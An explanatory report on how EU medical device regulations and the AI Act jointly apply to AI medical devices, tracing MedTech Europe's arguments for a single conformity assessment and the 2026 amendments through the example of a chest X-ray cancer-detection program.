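# MedTech Europe and the Double Assessment of AI Medical Devices under EU Law

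## How an AI medical device comes under two European laws

In the European Union, a medical device that contains artificial intelligence falls under two sets of rules. The older set consists of Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices (the MDR), in effect since May 2021, and Regulation 2017/746 on in vitro diagnostic devices such as blood tests (the IVDR), in effect since May 2022. The newer set is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which the Union adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. It covers AI across the economy, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most medical devices that contain AI are high-risk under the Act, so their manufacturers will have to satisfy both sets of rules.

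MedTech Europe is the trade association of the European medical technology industry, based in Brussels. According to its *About us* page, it began in October 2012 as an alliance between EDMA, which represented makers of in vitro diagnostics, and Eucomed, which represented makers of medical devices. Its members include national trade associations, pan-European product associations and large multinational manufacturers. MedTech Europe says it speaks for a field of some 38,000 businesses in a market worth roughly €170 billion in 2024. These figures cover more or less the whole industry. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft law to simplify the MDR and IVDR, gives nearly the same number of companies and takes its market figure from the association. It adds that about 90% of the companies are small or medium-sized.

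In March 2024, the association set out its position on the two laws in *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act*. It wants the independent bodies that already check devices to assess an AI device only once, under the procedures of the MDR or IVDR. It also wants one set of technical documents to serve as proof of compliance with both laws.

### Conformity assessment and the classes of device

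A manufacturer must show that a device meets the legal requirements before selling it in the EU. In this procedure, called the conformity assessment, the manufacturer tests the device, gathers clinical evidence and records the results in the technical documentation. For all but the simplest devices, a notified body must then check the work. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess a particular kind of product under a particular law. Once the notified body has issued a certificate, the manufacturer can declare that the device conforms and put the CE marking on it, which shows that it meets the applicable EU rules.

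Whether a notified body takes part depends on the risk class of the device, which follows from its intended purpose and inherent risks.

| Device class | Risk | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR Class I | Low | No, the manufacturer certifies the device itself |
| MDR Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Low | Yes, for that aspect only |
| MDR Class IIa | Low to medium | Yes |
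| MDR Class IIb | Medium to high | Yes |
| MDR Class III | High | Yes |
| IVDR Class A | Low for patient and public | Only if sterile |
| IVDR Class B | Moderate for the patient, low for the public | Yes |
| IVDR Class C | High for the patient, moderate for the public | Yes |
| IVDR Class D | High for patient and public | Yes |

Notified bodies were scarce when the two regulations took effect, and the European Commission blames the shortage for bottlenecks in certification. By December 2025, there were 51 for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR. Manufacturers therefore have reason to worry about delay, as well as cost, from any rule that would require assessment by a second body or a longer assessment by the first.

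### A program that reads chest X-rays

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that examines chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. The program marks suspicious areas on the image and indicates whether cancer is likely, and a doctor uses the result when making the diagnosis. It runs on the hospital's computers, and the company sells it separately from any X-ray machine.

The program is a medical device because the legal definition includes software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis. Rule 11 of the MDR, which covers software, determines its class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of a person's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's health. Software that monitors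 physiological processes is also in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

If a program overlooks a tumour, the patient can miss the months in which treatment would have worked, which points to Class III. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities chaired by the European Commission, reaches the same result in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) for a program that analyses images for melanoma and controls a laser scanner. The scanner is only in Class IIa, but the software is in Class III because its purpose is to diagnose cancer.

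The classification is open to some argument, though. The guidance, which the group revised in 2025, also contains a table that combines the gravity of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's information. In a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats is in Class III, software that "drives" clinical management is in Class IIb, and software that "informs" it is in Class IIa. On this reasoning, a tool that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in Class IIa, although the disease is cancer. A company that described the chest X-ray program as providing one piece of information among several might therefore argue for a lower class. It would have to keep to that description in its instructions and advertising, since both count as evidence of the intended purpose. The discussion below assumes that the program is in Class III.

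### The test in Article 6(1)

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I includes the MDR and IVDR, and for devices the third party is a notified body.

The chest X-ray program meets both conditions because it is a medical device in its own right and, as a Class III device, needs a notified body. It would also meet them in Class IIa or IIb, so the argument over its exact class matters a good deal under the MDR but does not affect its status under the AI Act. The way the company delivers the program does not affect that status either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that a software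 update, an add-on or a remote service can also be high-risk.

"High-risk" therefore has a different meaning in each law. A Class IIa device is of low to medium risk under the MDR, and any AI system that is such a device is nevertheless high-risk under the AI Act. The influence runs in one direction only. As the MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) explains, the device class decides whether the AI system is high-risk, and high-risk status never moves a device into a higher class. (The group issued this document jointly with the AI Board, the corresponding committee for the AI Act. Like the software guidance it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the laws mean.)

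Only AI devices that do not need assessment by a notified body avoid high-risk status. For software this means Class I, which is small because the MDCG reads the clause on diagnostic and therapeutic decisions as covering nearly all medical software. Its examples of Class I software include an app that turns selected symbols into speech for people with a communication disorder, and an app that calculates fertile days for a user who wants to conceive. Software for contraception is in Class IIb under a separate rule, so if two apps used AI to make much the same calculation from the same temperature readings, only the one for avoiding pregnancy would be high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing likewise concludes that the "vast majority" of AI devices need a notified body and that only a narrow group of self-certified ones may fall outside the high-risk category.

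Devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR are another exception. They need no notified body, so the MDCG does not count them as high-risk under Article 6(1). If a university hospital wrote the chest X-ray program for its own patients and met the conditions of Article 5(5), the high-risk duties that apply to the company's version would not apply to the hospital's, even though a missed tumour would be just as dangerous. High-risk status depends on the procedure that device law prescribes, which is only a rough measure of the danger to a patient.

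A Class I device with a measuring function needs a notified body only for the accuracy of its measurements, but the MDCG still treats AI in such a device as meeting the third-party condition. Devices that do not meet the condition remain subject to other parts of the AI Act. Article 5's bans on certain AI practices and Article 50's transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system, do not depend on the device class.

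### Safety components

The chest X-ray program is a device by itself. When an AI system is part of a larger device, the outcome depends on whether that part is a "safety component". Under the AI Act of 2024, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of people or property. The Act did not define "safety function".

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to a recital, the part of a law that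 gives its reasons, the old definition of a safety component was too unclear and risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified.

A hypothetical X-ray machine has two AI features. One learns how each operator likes the screen arranged. Its failure would annoy the operator, but it is not a safety component. The other adjusts the radiation dose to get a sharper picture. This feature is a safety component because a fault could expose the patient to too much radiation, even though the manufacturer may describe it as performance optimisation. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a household gas appliance in the same way. AI that improves combustion to save energy is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

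The change is therefore modest for medical devices. The Commission's draft, published in May 2026 and based on the old wording, already interpreted "safety function" almost exactly as the amended Act defines it. The new text gives manufacturers a stronger basis for excluding minor features of a scanner or an infusion pump from the high-risk category. It doesn't change the position of software that is itself the device, which never had to be a safety component to qualify as high-risk. Even if the cancer-detecting program were part of an X-ray machine, it would not be excluded on this basis, because the draft lists false negatives, in this case missed tumours, among the relevant failures.

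Under another amendment, a product no longer meets the third-party condition if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. A Class I device with a wireless connection will therefore not become high-risk merely because the rules on radio equipment require an outside assessment.

### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk device

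The requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. In the Act, the "provider" is the company known as the manufacturer under the MDR and IVDR, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital.

| Article of the AI Act | What it requires | Counterpart in the MDR and IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Compliance | Meet Articles 9 to 15, if convenient through the tests and documents that the product law already demands | None; the article connects the two laws |
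| 9. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Close, except for fundamental rights |
| 10. Data governance | Use relevant and representative data for training and testing, and examine them for bias | Partial: rules on clinical data exist, those on training data are mostly new |
| 11. Technical documentation | Keep a file that demonstrates compliance | Close |
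| 12. Record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically | Mostly new |
| 13. Transparency | Tell deployers how to interpret and use the output, and where the system's limits lie | Partial: devices already need instructions for use |
| 14. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise it and step in | Mostly new |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Close, except for attacks peculiar to AI, such as tampering with training data |

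The MDR would already require the maker of the chest X-ray program to prove that the program detects cancer reliably in the patients it is meant for. Article 10 of the AI Act would add requirements for the images used to train it. If those images came mostly from older men at a few hospitals, the maker would have to notice this and deal with it. Under Article 12, the maker would also have to build in logs so that someone can later reconstruct what the program did in a given case.

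The underlying dispute is over how much the AI Act adds to the existing device rules. The MDCG holds that the MDR and IVDR cover the risks of medical software but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems", so the AI Act should apply alongside them. MedTech Europe maintains that a device's documentation already covers the AI Act's requirements, and it lists the intended purpose, device description, instructions for use, design specifications, validation and testing, and risk management. The table shows a close or at least partial counterpart for each of these. The list does not include logging or human oversight, so the association's argument is strong on duplicated paperwork but weaker as a case that the AI Act adds nothing.

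These requirements apply directly to medical devices because the AI Act lists the MDR and IVDR in Section A of Annex I, along with the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and several other products. AI in a Section A product has to meet Articles 8 to 15 as written, in addition to the requirements of the product law, and under Article 43 the product's own conformity assessment covers compliance with those articles. Few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products under Section B, the other part of the annex. The AI requirements are applied to those products through later acts under the product law.

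The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the 2024 Act originally set. A device already on the market by then must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

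## One assessment by one notified body

MedTech Europe has warned of a double assessment since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Responding to the public consultation that August, MedTech Europe (2021) argued that the proposed duties were "thematically similar" to those in the MDR and IVDR but differed in detail. Unless legislators removed these differences, a manufacturer might in effect need certification by two notified bodies and two sets of technical documentation. The association acknowledged that the Commission did not intend this. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the Commission had recognised a risk of overlap and intended the Act to complement device law.

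The proposal already contained most of the remedy. Under Article 43(3), the maker of an AI device would follow the conformity assessment procedure of device law, which would include the AI requirements. A notified body for devices could check those requirements if certain of its competences had been assessed when it was designated. The proposal therefore never required a second notified body. Its weak point was the condition about competences, because a body that did not meet it could not check the AI requirements.

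MedTech Europe (2022) addressed that condition in December 2022, after the member states had agreed on their version of the Act. It feared that notified bodies might need a new assessment and notification under the AI Act, including another review of their competence. It asked that MDR and IVDR notified bodies with the necessary staff and expertise be eligible to carry out the AI assessment, which would reduce the risk of separate procedures for the AI component and the rest of the device.

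MedTech Europe called for a single assessment in February 2023, in a paper on the European Health Data Space, the Commission's proposed regulation on the exchange and reuse of health records. With that proposal, manufacturers of connected devices faced the prospect of assessments under three laws. MedTech Europe (2023) recommended one assessment by a notified body designated under the MDR or IVDR, with only the differences between the laws addressed separately. Under this version of the demand, someone would still check any requirements the AI Act added.

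The association repeated the point in June 2023, when it signed the *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* with twelve other health organisations, according to Citeline's *What Changes To The AI Act Would Benefit Medtech Most?*. The signatories warned of "two-track systems", one for the AI component and one for the device. They preferred the European Parliament's version of the Act, which treated AI duties as fulfilled where device law already addressed them.

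By March 2024 the text was final, and MedTech Europe welcomed the principle that compliance with the AI Act would be checked within the device procedure. Its remaining requests concerned the notified bodies. It asked that they be able to assess AI devices under their existing technology codes, which define the kinds of device a body may assess, and keep the same identification number under both laws. It also asked that the national authorities that designate and supervise them under the MDR and IVDR, called notifying authorities, do the same under the AI Act.

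### How Article 43(3) works

The European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online guide to the AI Act, still shows the 2024 wording. Under that wording, the provider of an AI system covered by a law in Section A of Annex I follows that law's conformity assessment procedure. The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act apply to the system and "shall be part of that assessment". Some powers from Annex VII, the AI Act's own procedure for assessment by a notified body, also apply. A body notified under the Section A law may check the AI requirements if its compliance with four paragraphs of Article 31 was assessed as part of that notification.

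The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI keeps this order, but the notified body must now also assess the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, and two more points of Annex VII apply. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out these points.

| Point of Annex VII | What it adds to the device assessment | Applies under |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The notified body examines the provider's quality management system against Article 17 | 2026 amendment |
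| 4.3 | Where its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate by remote connection | 2024 text |
| 4.4 | It can demand more evidence or further tests, and carries out its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it | 2024 text |
| 4.5 | It gets access to the model and its parameters if all other reasonable means of checking have failed | 2024 text |
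| 4.6, fifth paragraph | If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again | 2024 text |
| 5 | It audits the quality management system periodically and can visit the premises where the system is developed | 2026 amendment |

Article 43(3) leaves out the points of Annex VII under which a provider applies separately for an assessment of its AI documentation and receives a separate certificate. This omission is the best evidence that the legislators wanted one procedure.

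The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have removed the points on data (4.3 to 4.6) from the assessment of Section A products. BSI (2026), a large notified body, objected that bias, gaps in the data or inappropriate use of data might then go undetected. Parliament and Council kept the points in 2026. BSI sells assessments and so has an interest in their scope, but a clinical study does not necessarily cover the problems it raised.

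The company that makes the chest X-ray program would apply to one notified body, as it would without the AI Act. The body would examine the clinical evidence and the rest of the device file under the MDR. In the same assessment it would check, for example, whether the program keeps adequate logs and whether a radiologist can overrule it. If the file left doubts about the training images, the body could inspect them. If most came from older men at a few hospitals, it could ask for further tests on women and younger patients, and run its own tests if the results did not satisfy it. If the images fell short of the legal requirements, the company would have to retrain the program before applying again.

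Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of European notified bodies for medical devices, describes two difficulties in using these powers. A body that inspects patient images needs secure access and a data protection agreement with the manufacturer, which may be too demanding for both sides. A body that runs its own tests needs good images that the manufacturer did not supply, and the Union's planned system for sharing health data will not be fully working in time to provide them.

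The 2026 amendment also removed the possibility that some AI systems could have needed a second assessment procedure. These systems are covered by device law and also appear in Annex III, the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. One example might be a program that infers a psychiatric patient's emotions from facial expressions, since emotion recognition is on the list and has its own assessment rules. Under European Union law, the provider of such a system now follows the device procedure.

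### The "separate conformity pathway"

An AI device therefore does not go through two assessments, and the association's more recent statements are hard to reconcile with this. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Alexander Olbrechts (2026), the association's director for digital health, argued for assessing AI requirements entirely within device law. His first example was a member company that develops pathology software for detecting cancer, which must already demonstrate clinical validity, post-market surveillance and safety management over the product's lifetime under the MDR. He wrote that putting the AI part through a "separate conformity pathway" would repeat this work and add no check that meaningfully protects patients. He applied the same reasoning to another member, which manufactures continuous glucose monitors that use AI.

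Neither company faces a separate pathway, if a pathway means a procedure with its own application and certificate. The glucose monitor even illustrates the case for a single assessment under Article 43(3). A patient may decide how much insulin to take based on both a sensor reading and a prediction the software derives from it, so an assessor who looked at only one could miss a dangerous combination. Olbrechts concludes that the risk is inseparable from the device and belongs in the device framework. That is a good argument for assessing the software and the device together, as the AI Act already does.

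If he instead meant the additional requirements, the pathology example does not support him. Software that learned from tissue slides prepared and scanned in the same way by two laboratories could produce excellent results in a study at those laboratories and still fail on slides from elsewhere. A good assessor under the MDR might well ask about this, and Team-NB points out that its members have assessed AI in devices for years. But the AI Act gives the assessor an express right to see the training data, which is a meaningful safety check. Olbrechts himself welcomed Parliament's decision to keep the safeguards on data governance, logging and human oversight.

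On a third reading, which fits the facts better, "double" accurately describes the position of the notified body. In its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), submitted a few weeks earlier, MedTech Europe complained of "parallel designation procedures". The manufacturer has one assessment by one body, but that body may need two designations to carry it out.

### Designation and the supply of notified bodies

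The manufacturer still has reason to care whether its notified body is allowed to check the AI requirements. These requirements are part of the device assessment, so a body that is not allowed to check them cannot complete it, and Article 43(3) does not provide for a second body to certify the AI part alone. If the X-ray company's notified body lacked the necessary competence or designation, the company would have to move the whole device to another body, possibly while its competitors were doing the same. This is the association's stronger point, and having a single procedure makes it more pressing.

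Many notified bodies could in principle assess AI medical devices. Almost all of the 51 notified bodies under the MDR are authorised for the codes on medical software, according to BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German medical technology association. How many will be available for AI devices depends on what the authorities require of them.

Team-NB's members adopted their position on this in April 2025 by a unanimous vote of those present (Team-NB, 2025). They distinguished two routes. A body can apply for full designation under Article 30 of the AI Act, which Team-NB considered slow and intended mainly for the uses in Annex III, or an authority can rely on Article 43(3) to extend the body's existing designation under device law. Team-NB preferred an extension of the software codes, essentially what MedTech Europe had requested a year before. Team-NB was alarmed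 by suggestions in official discussions that this would not be allowed, and considered them contrary to Article 43(3).

Both routes also depend on national laws, and Team-NB observed that some member states were behind with theirs. It warned of a shortage of designated bodies and of possible "major disruption" in the market for medical software. The later postponement of the high-risk duties gave everyone another year, but in March 2026 MedTech Europe wrote that many member states had yet to appoint the notifying authorities that must designate the bodies. Marco Caproni of the notified body TÜV SÜD told a conference covered by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that his organisation was training staff and setting up procedures while it waited for the authorities to be named.

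There is less agreement on whether the bodies have the expertise. Team-NB expected them to build capacity smoothly and thought the main obstacles would be administrative and legal. According to RAPS, it had argued in December 2022 that bodies designated under the device regulations could already cover the proposed AI requirements, and that a further designation would take resources away from building competence. Olbrechts was less confident and wrote that the specialist skills are "not uniformly present across the network today". A device body must satisfy four paragraphs of Article 31, and BSI regarded those on independence, impartiality and integrity as close to what device law already requires. The fourth requires competent personnel. Authorities had examined the staff of MDR bodies for their knowledge of devices, but could not have examined them against the AI Act because it did not yet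 exist.

BSI's account is the most convincing of these because it comes from a notified body and goes against that body's own convenience. It also exposes a remaining difficulty in the law. Under the amended Article 43(3), a device body may assess AI systems if its compliance with the four paragraphs was assessed as part of its existing notification. A strict authority could conclude that hardly any body qualifies without a new examination, while a more lenient one could accept experience with medical software as sufficient. Two member states could then treat bodies with similar staff differently.

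It is also unclear how long device bodies may assess AI systems before they are designated under the AI Act. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties begin to apply to devices. According to a recital, their power to assess AI systems in the meantime lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself sets only a deadline for applying, with no end date for the power. If the X-ray company's notified body applied in January 2028 and was still waiting in August, it is unclear whether it could certify the program. BSI had asked the legislators to clarify what bodies may do during the 18 months, and warned that a fixed deadline could lead to rushed applications.

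Of the requests made in March 2024, the one about identification numbers was hardly necessary, because Article 35 of the AI Act already gives a body a single number even if it is notified under several laws. The request about authorities has largely succeeded. Under the amended Article 28, the authority responsible under the product law also handles the new joint designation procedure, unless the member state chooses another.

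The request to use existing technology codes failed. A new Annex XIV contains separate codes for designation under the AI Act, some referring to the product law and others to the type of AI. To assess the chest X-ray program, a body would need the code for AI systems under the MDR and code AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. If the company added a generative model that drafted the radiologist's report, the body would also need code AIH 0301. This system is more cumbersome than extending the software codes, but it distinguishes between kinds of expertise that a general software code would combine.

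### The single application

The Digital Omnibus is meant to reduce the work of obtaining two designations. Under the amended Article 28, a body can submit one application and undergo one "unified assessment procedure" to be designated under both the AI Act and a product law in Section A. Bodies already designated under the product law can also use the procedure, and Article 29 lets them reuse their existing documents and certificates. A body designated under both the MDR and the IVDR need apply only once for designation under the AI Act, and that designation covers both.

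The single application could be useless for medical devices because it is available only where the product law itself provides for one. When the Omnibus was still a proposal, BSI pointed out that the MDR does not, because its Article 38 requires a body to specify the assessment activities "as defined in this Regulation", which excludes those of the AI Act. The legislators kept the condition in the final text. Until they amend the MDR, MDR notified bodies can reuse their documents but have no right to the joint procedure.

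MedTech Europe called the single application an important step but found it insufficient. Separate laws would still govern the two designations, and a notified body would still have to meet additional requirements on subjects such as data governance and human oversight. It would need specialists, who are scarce because many other sectors want to hire them. The association therefore asked legislators to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, so that notified bodies would need only their designation under device law.

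The transfer would have removed the second designation without adding specialists, and the association wanted the AI requirements to remain. BSI proposed a narrower solution. Authorities would treat the AI designation as an extension of the existing one and examine only what is new, such as a body's ability to assess training data. Olbrechts also called for "AI-specific designation criteria" within device law, so a notified body would have to prove its competence in AI under either arrangement.

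## Overlapping documents, quality systems and duties after sale

The manufacturer of an AI device must prepare the evidence and monitor the device once hospitals are using it, whichever notified body does the assessment. Device law and the AI Act both regulate this work. The AI Act usually allows the manufacturer to do it once for both laws, and requires this for two documents.

| Duty | What the MDR and IVDR require | What the AI Act adds | How far the two can merge |
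|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A file on design, software, risks and clinical evidence | Training data, design choices, computing resources | One file is compulsory (Article 11(2)) |
| Declaration of conformity | A signed declaration | A declaration for the AI system | One declaration is compulsory (Article 47(3)) |
| Quality management | Procedures for design, production and follow-up | Procedures for data, record-keeping and human oversight | The manufacturer may use one system (Article 17(3)) |
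| Risk management | Control of risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights | The manufacturer may combine the two (Article 9(10)) |
| Post-market monitoring | Collection and analysis of experience with the device | Continued compliance with Articles 8 to 15, interaction with other AI | One plan, if it protects people equally well (Article 72(4)) |
| Incident reporting | Reports of serious harm to health | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights law | Each law covers different incidents (Article 73(10)) |

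### The general permission to merge

The broadest rule is Article 8(2) of the AI Act, which gives manufacturers "a choice of integrating, as appropriate," their testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures and documents that device law already requires (*Article 8, EU AI Act*). The company that makes the chest X-ray program could run one study at several hospitals and use the results both as clinical evidence under the MDR and as proof of accuracy under the AI Act. It would still have to meet every requirement of both laws.

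MedTech Europe objected in March 2024 that this wording left room for diverging interpretations, which would lead to confusion and delay. The words "as appropriate" support the objection. Where the AI Act calls for test results, one notified body might accept a reference to the clinical study while another might want a separate chapter, and the article gives no criterion for deciding. The association also wanted to know how far conformity with device law and its standards would count as conformity with the AI Act. Article 8(2) creates no such presumption, and a general one would be hard to defend, because a study of how many tumours a program finds does not show that the program keeps logs.

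The 2026 amendment partly addresses the objection. To avoid duplication, it requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties apply to devices. A company that hopes to certify a new program in late 2028 will probably have written much of its file by that August 2027 deadline. A recital in the European Union text states that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, so the legislators do not accept the association's premise.

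Until the guidelines appear, the most detailed help is in MDCG 2025-6, the June 2025 FAQ on the two laws, in which the MDCG (2025) strongly encouraged manufacturers to use Article 8(2). MedTech Europe complained in *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation* (2025) that this non-binding document does not even represent the Commission's official position. In August 2026, OpenRegulatory's online explanation, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), still listed the FAQ as current, although the July amendment had by then made several of its answers out of date.

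### Technical documentation and the declaration of conformity

Under the MDR and IVDR, the technical documentation describes the device and its software, including the software's architecture and how it processes data. The AI Act also requires the main design choices, the computing resources used for development and training, and a description of the training, validation and test data. Article 11(2) requires a single set of documents covering all of this. The file for the chest X-ray program would therefore contain both its clinical evaluation and the record of where its training images came from.

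MedTech Europe had asked only for guidelines confirming that manufacturers may do this, but the Act requires it. Guidelines could still be useful for settling how to arrange the file.

The 2026 amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", provide the AI information on a simplified form that notified bodies have to accept. Most device companies are small enough to qualify. However, the form replaces only the AI part of the device file, so the rest would be as long as usual.

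A merged file also comes under the sampling rules of device law. Before it issues a certificate, a notified body examines the documentation of at least one representative device per category in Class IIa of the MDR and Class B of the IVDR, and one per generic device group in Classes IIb and C. According to the MDCG, these rules still apply to AI devices. If a company made five similar programs in Class IIa, the notified body might look at the training data of only one before certifying all five. That saves the manufacturer time, but the other four could go on sale without anyone outside the company having checked them against the AI Act. The chest X-ray program would not benefit because it is in Class III, where a notified body examines the file of every device.

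The declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product, causes less trouble. Article 47 of the AI Act requires one declaration for all the EU laws that apply, which MedTech Europe welcomed. MedTech Europe also asked for the quality management certificates that notified bodies issue under the MDR and IVDR to show compliance with the AI Act, but the amended Article 43(3) does not specify what those certificates must state.

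### Quality management

Device manufacturers already need a quality management system. Article 17 of the AI Act also requires one and lists thirteen aspects it must cover. Several of these, such as testing and risk management, will be familiar to any device company. The MDCG says manufacturers may have to add data governance, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. The X-ray company could keep its procedures for complaints and design changes and write new ones for selecting and labelling images.

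Article 17(3) allows the company to add the new procedures to its existing quality system, and a recital of the 2026 amendment confirms this for products assessed for conformity under device law. The amendment also allows all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises to meet certain elements of Article 17 in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. The MDR and IVDR adjust quality system requirements to the device's risk class and type, not the company's size, so a start-up with a Class III program gets little relief from most of its obligations.

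### Risk management and the late standards

The AI Act and the MDR are most similar in how they treat risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the MDR uses practically the same words. Both require a continuous risk management process throughout the product's life. Device manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets them combine the Act's requirements with their existing process.

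MedTech Europe asked the Commission to confirm that compliance with the sectoral risk standards can fulfil the AI Act's obligations. In March 2026 it put this more cautiously, asking for such recognition "where appropriate". The qualification is necessary because ISO 14971 covers harm to people's health, to property and to the environment, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act also covers harm to fundamental rights.

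Suppose the chest X-ray program finds 95% of tumours in men and 85% in women. Under the MDR, the company would have to reduce the risk of missed tumours as far as possible and then weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. It might reasonably conclude that women, too, are better off with the program than without it. Under the AI Act, it would also have to consider whether the gap amounts to discrimination, and a benefit to patients overall would not rule that out. The company can keep both assessments in one risk file, but it needs different reasoning for each, and probably different experts.

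Human oversight shows why a company should still assess the risks under both laws together. The MDCG warns that the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk. A team that worked through the AI Act's oversight requirement separately could add a stop button that made the device more dangerous. This is a better argument for MedTech Europe's position than duplicated paperwork, and Article 9(10) already allows manufacturers to assess the risks together.

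Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into technical instructions. If a product follows such a standard, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. MedTech Europe feared from the start that their risk management standard might duplicate or conflict with ISO 14971. Article 40 of the Act requires the AI standards to be consistent with those for products. The association also wants international standards to take precedence over purely European ones, since its members sell the same devices worldwide.

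The standards are late. In August 2025 the association expected them in 2026, and in March 2026 it said they were still under development. When the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, it gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Under the amendment, the Commission is also to request standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together, which is close to what MedTech Europe wanted. But according to a recital, these joint standards should build on harmonised standards already published under each law, so they depend on AI standards that were still overdue when the amendment was made. Manufacturers can hardly count on having joint standards well before August 2028.

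### Clinical investigations

Manufacturers often have to test a new device on patients before a notified body can certify it. Such a test is called a clinical investigation under the MDR and a performance study under the IVDR. At this stage the device has no CE marking, and under device law it does not count as on the market or in service.

The AI Act of 2024 was less clear. It defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use directly to the deployer, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. If the X-ray company gave its program to three hospitals for a trial, they would use it for its intended purpose, looking for lung cancer. MedTech Europe therefore worried that the program would need a CE marking under the AI Act before the trial meant to produce the evidence for its CE marking. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not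 testing in real-world conditions. Article 60, which permits real-world testing, originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III.

The MDCG took the view that a clinical investigation is real-world testing and may go ahead under the MDR or IVDR. It relied on a clause in Article 60 that preserves the rules on testing devices. The 2026 amendment strengthens the basis for this view. Article 60 now covers products under Section A of Annex I, and it allows testing at any time before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Testing that happens before a system is put into service can't itself count as putting it into service, so the association's original fear now has little basis.

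MedTech Europe had called the proposed version an improvement but still asked for an explicit exemption, so that manufacturers would not have to apply two sets of rules to one study. The legislators did not grant it. This narrower concern is reasonable because Article 60 has its own conditions, including a testing plan and a six-month limit, which the manufacturer can extend by another six months. A two-year trial to find out which patients developed cancer could comply with the MDR but exceed that limit. The amendment leaves other EU law on testing unaffected, but it does not state that compliance with the MDR replaces the conditions of Article 60.

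### Monitoring and incident reports after sale

Once the chest X-ray program is on sale, the MDR requires the company to collect and analyse experience with it and correct any faults. The AI Act's version of this duty, called post-market monitoring, also covers continued compliance with Articles 8 to 15. According to the MDCG, the main change is that manufacturers must, where relevant, examine how their system interacts with other AI. For example, a hospital might install a second program that sharpens X-ray images before the first one analyses them, and the sharpening could hide faint tumours. Hospitals must also monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer, which may otherwise never learn that a radiologist has corrected a result.

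Article 72(4) lets the manufacturer include all this in its existing plan if the level of protection is equivalent. The original 2024 Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The amended version requires only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. A device company can therefore start from its existing plan, but it will get the guidance only eleven months before needing it.

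Incident reporting is the clearest case of lawmakers removing an overlap in advance. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to health, which manufacturers already report under device law. But Article 73(10), as set out on the compliance website myctrl.tools (*Article 73.10*), requires makers of medical devices to report under the Act only infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. They send these reports to an authority chosen by the member state. If an AI device missed a tumour and the patient died, the manufacturer would report the death under the MDR alone.

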